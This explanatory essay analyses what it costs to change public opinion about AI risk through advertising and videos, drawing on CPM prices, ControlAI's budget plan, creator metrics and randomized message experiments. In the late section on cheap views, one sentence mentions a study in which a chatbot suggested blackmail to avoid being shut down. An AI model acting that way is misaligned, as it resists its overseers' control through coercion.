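# The cost per persuaded person of advertising about AI risk

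## What a cost per persuaded person counts

Donors considering funding advertising about the dangers of advanced AI want to know what it costs to change one person's opinion in a way that lasts. The usual measure is the cost per persuaded person, which is total spending divided by the number of additional people who hold the intended opinion at a stated date after the campaign. Two analysts can get very different figures from the same campaign if they count different people or different changes of mind.

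A large amount of money could go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI developer OpenAI, held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The seven cofounders of Anthropic, a rival developer that went public in November 2026, have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, some $112 billion at the offering price. No one knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. The founders have not settled amounts, timing or recipients, and the company describes the pledges as revocable in its own filing, as Canelakes (2026) reported for Fortune in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, which will not pay for lobbying or political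 giving, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. That exclusion might also cover some issue advertising. Even a small fraction of the total would change the field, since yearly spending on safety is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a nonprofit that funds AI safety projects.

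Some writers propose spending billions of the new money on productions for streaming platforms, national advertising campaigns and movement building, alongside lobbying and electoral work. They argue that a research field of a few thousand people cannot absorb such sums quickly, but the media and advertising industries can. They also think most Americans already favor rules for AI but don't care enough about the subject to vote on it.

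The general direction has some independent support. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a review commissioned by the research organization Rethink Priorities, Dickens judged policy advocacy and communication neglected. But the review mostly concerned getting governments and companies to adopt specific measures, which is different from buying airtime, and a neglected activity can still be a poor use of money.

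### The formula

Advertisers buy impressions. An impression is one display of an advertisement to one person, whether or not that person pays attention. Sellers quote the price per thousand impressions, or CPM ("cost per mille"). Most campaigns show the same person the same advertisement several times, so calculating the cost per person reached also requires the frequency, which is the average number of impressions each reached person receives. Production, staff and message testing add fixed costs, which have to be spread over everyone the campaign reaches.

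That covers the price of reaching someone. What the reaching achieves depends on two further quantities. The persuasion effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of people holding the intended opinion in a group assigned the message and the share in a comparison group. The survival share is the fraction of that effect still present at a stated later date. Put together:

> cost per persuaded person = (fixed cost per person reached + frequency × CPM / 1,000) / (persuasion effect × survival share)

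In a hypothetical campaign, a group spends $50,000 making and testing a video and shows it to 500,000 people, so the fixed cost is $0.10 per person reached. Each person sees the video five times on average, at a CPM of $20, which adds another $0.10 (5 × 20 / 1,000). Reaching one person therefore costs $0.20. The video raises the share who hold the intended opinion by 1 percentage point, or 0.01, and a quarter of that gain remains three months later. The cost per persuaded person at three months is 0.20 / (0.01 × 0.25), or $80. The totals give the same result, since the group spends $100,000 and initially persuades 5,000 people, of whom 1,250 are still persuaded after three months.

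The numerator is a sum of costs and the denominator is a product, so an error in one cost changes only part of the total, while an error in the persuasion effect changes the whole result by the same factor. If the group negotiates the CPM down by half, the cost per persuaded person falls only from $80 to $60, because production costs stay the same. If the true persuasion effect is 0.2 points instead of 1, the cost rises fivefold, to $400.

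The 5,000 in this example is the number of net persuaded people, meaning those the message won over to the intended opinion minus those it drove away from it. The video might have won over 7,000 viewers and put off 2,000 who used to agree. Comparing two groups shows only the difference, which for most purposes is the number a donor should want.

The top and bottom of the fraction must also describe the same people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in splitting persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and can only then accept it. An experiment that makes participants watch a video measures only acceptance. The advertiser pays for impressions, many of which are shown after the viewer has left the room, so an effect from forced exposure must be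 reduced before it is combined with a price per impression. The paper reduces its effect heavily, then applies the formula with one impression per person and no fixed cost, which gives $100 per persuaded voter. It rightly omits a separate survival share, which would count the fading twice, because its starting effect was measured about a month after viewing.

### The persuasion rate

Economists who study media and campaigns often report another number, which is easy to confuse with the persuasion effect. It comes from DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, a 2007 paper on what happened to voting when cable companies began to carry the conservative news channel. Their persuasion rate is the share of people who received a message, did not already agree with it, and came to agree because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, write it like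 this:

> f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do the desired thing (vote a certain way, say), eT and eC are the shares of each group that received the message, and y0 is the share who would have done it with no message. In any group, the people who do the desired thing are those who would have done it anyway plus a fraction f of the exposed people who would not have. Writing this as an equation for each group, subtracting one from the other, and solving for f gives the formula.

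The last factor adjusts for the baseline. Suppose 60% of the public already agree that governments should restrict dangerous AI systems, everyone in the treatment group sees the advertisement, and nobody in the control group does. A 1-point gain then means the advertisement persuaded 1/40, or 2.5%, of the people who did not already agree. The same gain would mean 1.25% with a baseline of 20% and 10% with a baseline of 90%.

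Low exposure inflates the rate in the same way. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailer raises turnout by 1 percentage point where 80% already vote, and only 10% of the treatment group receives it. The persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

This is why the Fox News result can look very small or very large, depending on who counts as exposed. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns where the channel arrived. Only a minority of residents became viewers because of its arrival, so DellaVigna and Kaplan divided the vote gain by the growth in audience. When they counted anyone who recalled watching in the past week as a viewer, they found that the channel had convinced 3 to 8% of viewers who were not already voting Republican. When they counted only people who recorded at least one full half hour in a week-long viewing diary, the same vote gain gave a figure of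 11 to 28%.

A donor can avoid that ambiguity by dividing total spending by total net converts, since neither number depends on who counts as a viewer. Using a persuasion rate in place of a persuasion effect would understate the cost. In the invented campaign, if 60% agreed beforehand, using the 2.5% rate instead of the 1-point effect would lower the result from $80 to $32. A donor who has only the rate can convert it to an effect by multiplying it by the share of people who do not yet agree and by the share of those paid for who receive the message.

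The formula also assumes that the message repels nobody. In the version of the campaign with 7,000 gained and 2,000 lost, the message won over 3.5% of the 200,000 viewers who disagreed, but the formula gives 2.5%. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) treats the formula's result as a standard estimate of a treatment effect, rescaled by the share of people not yet converted. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) separates this "forward" rate from a "backward" rate, the share of people now taking the action who do so because of the message. If agreement rose from 60% to 61% and the message repelled nobody, the campaign's effect could accurately be reported as a rise of 1 percentage point, a forward rate of 2.5% or a backward rate of about 1.6% (1/61).

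### Persuaded of what?

Published estimates often run together four outcomes that a campaign about AI risk might change:

- Awareness of the risk: the person has heard that some experts think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
- Concern: the person is worried about it.
- Support for a policy: the person favors some definite measure, such as mandatory safety testing before release.
- Salience: the issue weighs more in the person's votes and political actions, whichever side the person takes.

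Awareness, concern and support for regulation can change separately. Someone may learn of the argument and find it silly, or worry a good deal and still oppose regulation. A cost per newly aware person and a cost per new supporter therefore measure different outcomes. The cost per newly aware person will probably be lower, since a viewer only has to remember the message, not accept it.

Estimates most easily miss salience, which is how important people think an issue is. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla measured it separately in an experiment that got Fox News viewers to watch CNN. In an interview with the research network EGAP, *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they report effects on salience as well as on factual beliefs and attitudes. The viewers who switched were far less likely than the control group to rate the issues Fox News emphasized as important, and they rated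 COVID-19, which CNN covered much more, as more important.

Backers of the proposal to spend billions on media say that most people already want AI regulated but don't act on it. If they are right, a campaign could succeed completely by their standard without producing one new supporter, and its cost per persuaded person, based on policy support, would be infinite. A campaign could also fail by their standard at a low cost per persuaded person, if it won many new supporters who never thought about the subject again.

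Research on voting makes a roughly similar distinction. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter on the Fox News data, separates the persuasion rate (Democratic voters who switched) from a mobilization rate (nonvoters who turned out). A switcher is worth more to a campaign, because switching adds one vote to one party and takes one from the other, while a mobilized nonvoter only adds one. There is no comparable way to weigh a person who newly supports an AI policy against an existing supporter who begins to vote on it.

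Most persuasion rates in the economics literature measure behavior. DellaVigna and Gentzkow deliberately left out research whose main outcome was self-reported attitudes. A persuasion rate for turnout, based on public voting records, is therefore a poor estimate of how often people change their answers in a survey about AI, where they can say yes without having to do anything.

### Why a shift on a scale is not a count of people

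Everything so far assumes that each person either holds the intended opinion or does not. Many experiments instead measure opinion on a scale, say from 0 (not at all worried) to 100 (extremely worried), and report how much the message changed the average. A 2-point rise in the average could come from 2% of people going from 0 to 100, from everyone moving up 2 points, or from a fifth of the sample going from 70 to 80 while nobody else moved. In the last case the message converted no one, because the people who moved were already worried. A 2-point rise therefore does not show that 2% of people changed their minds.

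To count persuaded people, an analyst has to choose a cut-off and assume how answers are distributed around it. Suppose anyone above 50 counts as concerned, the message moves everyone up by 2 points, and answers form a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 20. If the average starts at 50, answers are most concentrated at the cut-off, and about 4% of people cross it. If the average starts at 70, about 2.3% cross. If opinion is split into two groups near the ends of the scale, hardly anyone crosses. At $0.20 per person reached, and before any of the effect fades, the cost per persuaded person is about $5 in the first case and $9 in the second, and could be almost anything in the third.

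In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared campaign advertisements with a chatbot on three political issues, using a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The advertisements outperformed the chatbot by 0.059 points, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.018). When the researchers recoded the same answers as support or no support, the advantage was no longer detectable (p = 0.896). Presumably the extra movement was among people who did not switch between support and no support.

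Their first experiment suggests that, even within one study, no fixed factor converts a change in average opinion into a number of people persuaded. A three-minute video in favor of letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition moved an index of opinion by 0.349 points, about 9% of the scale's range, while support for the tuition policy itself rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the effect on the index was 0.196 points, about 5% of the range, and the gain in support was about 5 percentage points. The comparison is loose because the index averages three questions and the share of supporters comes from only one of them. Taken at face value, though, 56% of the effect on the index survived, compared with under 40% of the gain in supporters. An analyst who takes the initial effect from one measure and the surviving share from the other will therefore misstate the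 cost by nearly half.

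## The cost of putting an AI risk message in front of someone

A donor can estimate the cost of reaching a person in advance better than any other quantity in the formula, because advertisers can look up what platforms charge for impressions. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, has published a plan with enough numbers to check. The plan, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, proposes spending $16 million a year on advertisements ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). The budget also covers staff, briefings for lawmakers and policy work.

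### What $16 million buys

Miotti and colleagues take $9 as the average CPM on YouTube, with a range from $3 to $23 depending on the advertisement and the campaign. $16 million would buy about 1.8 billion impressions at a CPM of $9, 5.3 billion at $3 and 700 million at $23. They mention roughly 2 billion impressions in the United States, ten times their current 200 million, which includes views they didn't pay for.

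They also assume that 60% of their advertising money goes to the United States, but they don't make clear whether the $16 million is the American share or the worldwide total. If it is the total, $9.6 million goes to American advertisements, which buys 1.1 billion impressions at $9 per thousand or 420 million at $23. If it is the American share, the worldwide advertising bill is about $27 million, more than half the whole budget. Their figure of 2 billion American impressions fits better if the $16 million is the American share, but they offer that figure only as an order of magnitude.

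To calculate how often each person would see the advertisements, they assume 800 million impressions, close to the bottom of their range. That is three impressions each if spread evenly over about 267 million American adults, 30 each if concentrated on 10% of adults, and 60 each if concentrated on 5%. The arithmetic is right, and the assumption is cautious. Buying 800 million impressions with $16 million implies a CPM of $20, so reaching one person 30 times costs $0.60. At the average CPM of $9, it would cost $0.27, and $16 million would reach about 22% of adults 30 times.

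The reason to concentrate impressions on fewer people is a marketing rule of thumb that people need to see a message 7 to 10 times before they remember it. By this rule, almost nobody would remember anything if each adult saw only three impressions. Miotti and colleagues treat 7 to 10 as a bare minimum and apply it to each of their key messages separately. At $9 per thousand impressions, showing someone one message ten times costs 9 cents, but a campaign with three messages would need 21 to 30 impressions per person, or 19 to 27 cents. Even with an average of 30, heavy YouTube users might see the advertisements a hundred times and light users twice.

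The rule is about memory, so at best it gives the price of awareness. Miotti and colleagues expect further exposures to keep having an effect, perhaps even after hundreds, because their message is unfamiliar and complicated and because they want people to bring it up in conversation. They acknowledge that no academic research supports this. Whether they are right matters a good deal for the cost, since going from 10 exposures to 30 triples the price of reaching someone, and the extra money is mostly wasted if most of the effect comes early.

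Fixed costs are small at this scale. ControlAI would employ about six people to run the campaign at $100,000 to $200,000 each, which adds 4 to 8% to the $16 million, before production costs. The extra costs can be much larger for a single expensive slot. A marketing expert told Fortune (2026) that producing a Super Bowl advertisement and promoting it afterwards add significantly to the price of the airtime.

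The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, has already spent on a comparable scale. It put $8 million into an American campaign in February 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Protect what's human*). At $9 per thousand, that would buy about 890 million impressions, or three per adult, if none of the money went to production. One of the campaign's one-minute advertisements is about whether children will grow up with human friends and teachers, and another praises the people who built America before calling for AI regulation. Miotti and colleagues think general unease about AI is insufficient and sometimes harmful, and want people to understand the risk of extinction specifically, so by their standard many of those impressions might have no value.

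### Prices in other places

Other estimates of advertising prices are higher than ControlAI's average. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, a comparison by Abramovitch and Austin Chen of the funder Manifund, puts paid promotion on YouTube at $0.03 per view, or $30 per thousand. Abramovitch assumes that a view lasts about 15 seconds. Part of the gap may come from counting views rather than impressions, because an advertiser can pay for an impression that the viewer skips almost at once.

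By Abramovitch's figures, a 30-second slot in the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and had an audience of about 120 million, or $67 per thousand viewers. Miotti and colleagues say they could afford such a slot with a much larger budget, but they aren't sure it would be a good use of money. OpenAI planned to charge around $60 per thousand for advertisements in ChatGPT, according to *AI Super Bowl Ad Race*, a blog post by the marketing firm Previsible. Advertisers may since have paid something different from this announced price.

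| Medium | Price per thousand | Ten exposures | Thirty exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, low end (Miotti and colleagues) | $3 | $0.03 | $0.09 |
| YouTube, average (Miotti and colleagues) | $9 | $0.09 | $0.27 |
| YouTube, high end (Miotti and colleagues) | $23 | $0.23 | $0.69 |
| YouTube, paid views (Abramovitch) | $30 | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| ChatGPT (Previsible) | $60 | $0.60 | $1.80 |
| Super Bowl (Abramovitch) | $67 | $0.67 | $2.00 |

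An exposure means different things in different rows. Someone who sits through a 30-second ad during a football game has probably taken in more than someone waiting to press "skip", so the more expensive medium may not cost more per person who takes in the message.

### Why the price rises with scale

A small campaign can buy the cheapest impressions, but a larger one uses those up and then has to outbid other advertisers for more expensive ones or show the same people the same advertisement again. The cost of the next impression (the marginal cost) therefore rises above the average cost.

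Miotti and colleagues allow for this when they consider budgets of $500 million to $1 billion. In their worst case, spending 30 times as much on advertising buys only 4 times as many impressions. Starting from $16 million and 800 million impressions, that means spending $480 million for 3.2 billion impressions, enough to reach every American adult a dozen times. The average CPM rises from $20 to $150. The extra 2.4 billion impressions cost $464 million, or about $193 per thousand, nearly ten times the original price.

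They think it much more likely that 30 times the money would buy 10 to 15 times the impressions. The average CPM would then be $40 to $60, and the additional impressions would cost about $41 to $64 per thousand. Either way, a donor who joins a very large campaign should not expect to pay the $9 CPM that a small campaign pays.

The cost per persuaded person could rise even faster than these multiples, which cover only the price of impressions. If the people a campaign reaches last are half as persuadable as the people it reaches first, a tenfold increase in that price becomes a twentyfold increase in the cost of persuading one more person. Miotti and colleagues suspect that a campaign of this size would have run out of people whom advertisements alone can mobilize. They also think the cost could be pushed down as people begin to hear about the issue from each other and treat it as a normal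 part of politics. They call modeling the net effect in advance "a fool's errand", which is fair, but a donor then has little reason to assume that the two effects cancel out.

### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Donors can also pay for videos that people choose to watch. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established channel drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on its program for creators.

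To compare such videos, Abramovitch proposes the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

> quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Where creators did not send him their own data, he usually assumed that viewers watched 33% of a video. The other three are weights that he set by judgment:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person drawn at random from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence or resources counts for more. Normal values run from 0.1 to 100.
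- Qf is the fidelity of the message, or how well the video conveys something important. The reference is an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. If two minutes of another video are worth one of his, that video gets 0.5. Normal values run from 0.01 to 10.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with the donor's own values, from 1 for the message the donor most wants to spread to −1 for its opposite.

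The score per dollar is the total divided by the cost, counting unpaid work at its market value and subtracting any revenue. Good AI safety channels scored around 150 to 300. For comparison, Abramovitch calculates that paid promotion on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar and a Super Bowl slot buys about the same, before production costs. Paying people the average world wage of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar.

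The gap between 8 and 300 exaggerates the channels' advantage, because only the second number includes the weights. Abramovitch triples the Super Bowl figure to 24 for its mostly American audience, and the same adjustment would raise the figure for YouTube promotion to viewers in the United States. ControlAI's assumed prices would also narrow the gap. At $9 per thousand impressions and 15 seconds per impression, a dollar buys about 28 viewer-minutes. Videos that people choose to watch would probably still provide more viewer-minutes per dollar, though by a smaller margin.

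The choice of weights can also affect the scores more than the data does. Within the ranges Abramovitch calls normal, the product of Qa and Qf can be anything from 0.001 to 1,000, a factor of a million. He invites readers to enter their own values, and says he is more interested in starting a comparison than in moving large amounts of money. His scores are also averages over past spending, whereas a donor wants to know what the next dollar would do. He concedes that estimating this is a different exercise.

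### The dispute over the data

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who posts interview clips about AI on TikTok, replied that the estimate of his watch time was about ten times too low. He also said his clips had cost $8,000 of grant money, not the $24,000 in the spreadsheet. Correcting both moved his score from 18 to 389, which would have put him above the range for good channels.

Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but would not lower the cost, and instead raised it to $26,000, for 13 weeks of work at the $2,000 a week that Trazzi had requested from funders. He argued that if unpaid work were left out, creators could improve their scores by going unpaid for a while, even though they would expect a salary later. He had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes but received a number of views, so he estimated the watch time.

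Trazzi then accepted the $26,000 for the sake of argument and supplied a total of 4.15 million viewer-minutes, which gives 160 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting. He compared this with the same 18 as before, although he had described 389 as a quality-adjusted score, so the size of the correction is uncertain. Abramovitch had given the TikTok clips a combined weight of 0.1, while Trazzi arrived at about 1 after halving one of his own values in response to criticism. The same data therefore give a score of 16 with Abramovitch's weight and about 160 with Trazzi's.

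Trazzi also found that the spreadsheet credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, the total for the institute's whole channel, when the podcast itself had about 1 million. Viewers watched 12% of his own most popular podcasts on average, compared with the assumed 33%. Miles reported that the figures for his channel omitted most of his relevant viewing, which was on another channel, and overstated his funding. He estimated that his cost-effectiveness was 12 to 15 times higher than listed, though part of that difference again depends on whether to count unpaid time.

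With errors this large, a donor can learn very little from a twofold difference between two channels. Parts of the ranking may still be right, since several creators had supplied their own records.

### What a watched hour is worth

Costs are better documented for two long videos from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and launched a video program about AI risks in 2025. The first, about a scenario called AI 2027, cost about $160,000 including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours. Abramovitch had earlier put its cost at $126,000. The second, about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost about $174,000, and people watched it for 419,000 hours. The organization reports costs of $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of viewing. An hour of viewing from paid promotion would cost $7.50 at 8 viewer-minutes per dollar.

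Nobody could have counted on these successes. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video, which got 8.9 million. If it had drawn 50,000 and people had watched for the same length of time, an hour of viewing would have cost about $20. At 15,000 views it would have cost $68, nine times the price of paid promotion. A donor who funds new videos can't know which ones will succeed, so a fair estimate of the cost per hour includes the videos that few people watched.

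80,000 Hours also estimated that an hour of video viewing is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Video viewers are less likely to belong to the group it wants to reach and probably engage less deeply than readers, but most of them would not have found the organization otherwise. With this adjustment, $0.11 per viewing hour becomes $0.33 to $33 per equivalent reading hour, and $0.39 becomes $1.17 to $117. The organization judges that even at 1/300, the cost is toward the lower end of what it considers worthwhile for its other programs. But it is a career adviser, so it may value one reader who changes jobs more than thousands who change an opinion.

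### Cheap views and people who already agree

YouTube recommends videos to people who seem likely to watch them. 80,000 Hours announced its first video in a newsletter with 500,000 recipients, but the share of people who clicked on the video still rose over time. The team took this as a sign that YouTube was finding viewers who liked the video even more than the early audience had. Paid campaigns that aim for cheap clicks work similarly, because the software learns to show the advertisement to the kind of person who clicks. Many of the people who click on a video warning about AI will already be worried about AI.

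An audience that mostly agrees with the message already is cheap to reach, but the ads persuade few people in it, because a person who already agrees cannot become a new supporter. Suppose one audience costs $0.05 per person to reach and 90% of its members already hold the intended opinion, while another costs $0.15 per person and 50% do. If the message wins over 5% of those who disagree in each audience, it persuades 0.5% of the first audience and 2.5% of the second. Before any of the effect fades, each persuaded person costs $10 in the first audience and $6 in the second.

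ControlAI's suggestion that larger budgets could focus on the most engaged 10% of Americans runs into this problem. That focus might be sensible for getting supporters to write to lawmakers. But it could be among the worst ways to change opinions, unless political engagement has little to do with worry about AI.

Advertising that interrupts people reaches more of those who would never have looked for the subject, but they give it less attention. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues against building superintelligence, launched a video campaign with plans for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone, so viewers have to visit a website to hear the argument. Another user answered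 that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. If rcc is right, only people who care enough to look up the full argument receive it, and the institute is paying to show everyone else an unexplained warning.

The number of actions viewers take is no better a measure of how many were persuaded, though it does differ between videos. According to Trazzi, a small channel called Siliconversations devoted a whole video to asking viewers to email their representatives, which led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A ControlAI collaboration with a much larger channel drew about 18 times as many views but many fewer emails. Some of the people who sent emails may have changed their minds while watching, but others surely agreed already and had never had such an easy way to say so.

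Another problem with counting minutes watched is that Abramovitch's formula gives one person who watches for 100 minutes the same weight as 100 people who watch for one minute each. Dickens, who wrote the review of the field for Rethink Priorities, objected that the hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. When he ranked the same channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips ranked far above the others. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video but sometimes do after a long podcast or a book. Both arguments are plausible, and they support different rankings.

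Neither ranking measures belief, and a skeptic who watches a whole video adds as many minutes as a viewer it persuades. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos and so has a stake in the matter, pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds. He suggested that an honest title for Abramovitch's comparison would refer to the cost per view. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they behave differently afterwards.

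A video can gain views for reasons unrelated to its argument. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI risk, has described making a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but went on to reach 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. The new title greatly lowered the cost per view but gave viewers no better reason to change their minds.

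## How far AI risk messages move opinion in experiments

A randomized experiment can show whether a video changed people's minds, which view counts can't. Researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not, then ask everyone the same questions. The two groups are alike on average beforehand, so any difference in their answers comes from the message or from chance. Only some tests of AI risk messages use random assignment. Others survey people before and after a message, or only after it, and can produce much larger estimates.

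### Randomized experiments

In the largest test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. The experiments also measured belief in the catastrophic risk itself, which is the more useful result for a donor.

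One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the style was much the same across the groups that read them.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the extinction headlines raised the average rating by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the average rose by 0.31. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and when that many are tested, a few will look true by chance. After they corrected for this, both results on the 5-point scale were still statistically significant, but the result on the 10-point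 scale was not (its p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.25).

The effect is also smaller on the longer scale as a share of the scale's range. The headlines moved the average by 6 to 7% of the range on the 1 to 5 scale, which is 4 points wide, and by 3% on the 1 to 10 scale, which is 9 points wide. Converting these shifts into a share of people requires an assumption about how widely answers vary, taken here as a standard deviation of 30% of the range. If the average person sits at the cut-off for being concerned, the headlines push 8 or 9% of people over it by the short scale and about 5% by the long one. If the cut-off is one standard deviation above the average, the figures are about 6% and 3%. Under these assumptions, the effect is between 3 and 9 percentage points.

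Some of this increase may have little to do with the argument about extinction. The same headlines also raised ratings of AI's immediate dangers, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 was not statistically significant after the correction. Those increases are half to two thirds as large as the ones for catastrophic risk. Since the control group read nothing, the extinction headlines may simply have reminded people that AI worries them, or revealed what the researchers were studying.

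Even an experiment with thousands of participants can give a misleading result. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines seemed to lower people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 on the 1-to-10 scale. In the third, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11, indistinguishable from zero.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, and whether they favored policies to govern AI. Their article focuses on beliefs about risk, but another analyst could use the public data to estimate the effect on these outcomes, which are closer to what a donor wants to buy.

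Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, measured support for policies. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the dangers, another took a hopeful tone and described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third mixed the two, moving from fear to hope.

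The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, about 300 people each, the margin of error on that 7-percentage-point difference is between 3 and 4 points. The share of readers who rated the risk "extremely low" was a third of the share in the control group. These figures cover only the two ends of the scale, so they don't show how many people moved from mild to serious concern.

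All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The most frightening message may therefore not win the most support for a given policy, so a donor who cares about a policy should test how much each message raises support for it.

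Johanna attributes the hopeful article's result partly to readers finding it credible and believing that regulation would work. This explanation is harder to establish than the articles' effects, because she could assign people an article but not a belief about it. Readers may have found the hopeful article more convincing because they already favored regulation. She used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

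Both of these studies used text, while advertisers mostly buy video. For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), the polling firm Blue Rose Research pooled survey experiments on more than 1,000 short videos. Populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The sample script promises a new job, health care and secure housing to anyone who loses work to AI, and proposes to make corporations and billionaires pay. This suggests that AI can be a persuasive subject for a video, but an increase in support for Democrats doesn't imply an increase in support for safety testing.

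*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered trial, shows every participant an educational video. Some watch one about technology replacing workers, others one about technology making workers more productive, and the control group one about the Coase theorem, an idea from economics. This makes differences in answers easier to attribute to the videos' content than if the control group saw nothing. A test of an advertisement about catastrophic risk could copy this design.

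### A placebo argument about music

A much more casual test gives a reason to care about placebos. The research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main poll, for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It asked them how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. The group doesn't say whether it assigned the arguments at random.

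In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from around 24%. Participants changed their estimates much more often when they entered them with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

AI Impacts included one fake among the eleven arguments, a paragraph introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which was only about how AI might contribute substantially to music production. It did poorly at raising estimates, though two of the real arguments did worse, and participants rated it the third most compelling. With about 45 people per argument, the order is mostly noise. Still, if people respond to a paragraph about music much as they respond to a real argument, some of the movement in any survey of this kind comes from asking the question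 twice.

The direction of the effect depended on whether participants also saw counterarguments. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The first poll had only 40 people, and the polls may have differed in other ways, but the reversal is a problem for advertisers because even if they leave counterarguments out of their own message, opponents can make them elsewhere.

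The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, although campaigners use it often. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but the median participant had already said 11%. A reader of the results plausibly suggested that people may have moved toward the experts' number, which for most of them meant lowering their estimate.

### What people find compelling

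Some message tests measure which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changes an opinion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling messages from a different set of four. This format prevented participants from rating every message highly.

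Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of any personal experience to relate the danger to. These explanations are all possible, but a ranking isn't enough to distinguish between them.

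Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message, about an AI that was a good therapist but made its user doubt reality, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often.

More importantly for a donor, the most appealing message may not persuade the most people. In a separate survey across five countries, 57% of the public were already concerned about AI's effect on jobs. A message that repeats this concern will be popular among people who don't need persuading. Fewer people have thought about extinction, so a message about it might appeal to fewer people but change more minds. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones, but the extinction headlines still raised their belief in catastrophe.

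A popular message does not necessarily lead to political action. In focus groups by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

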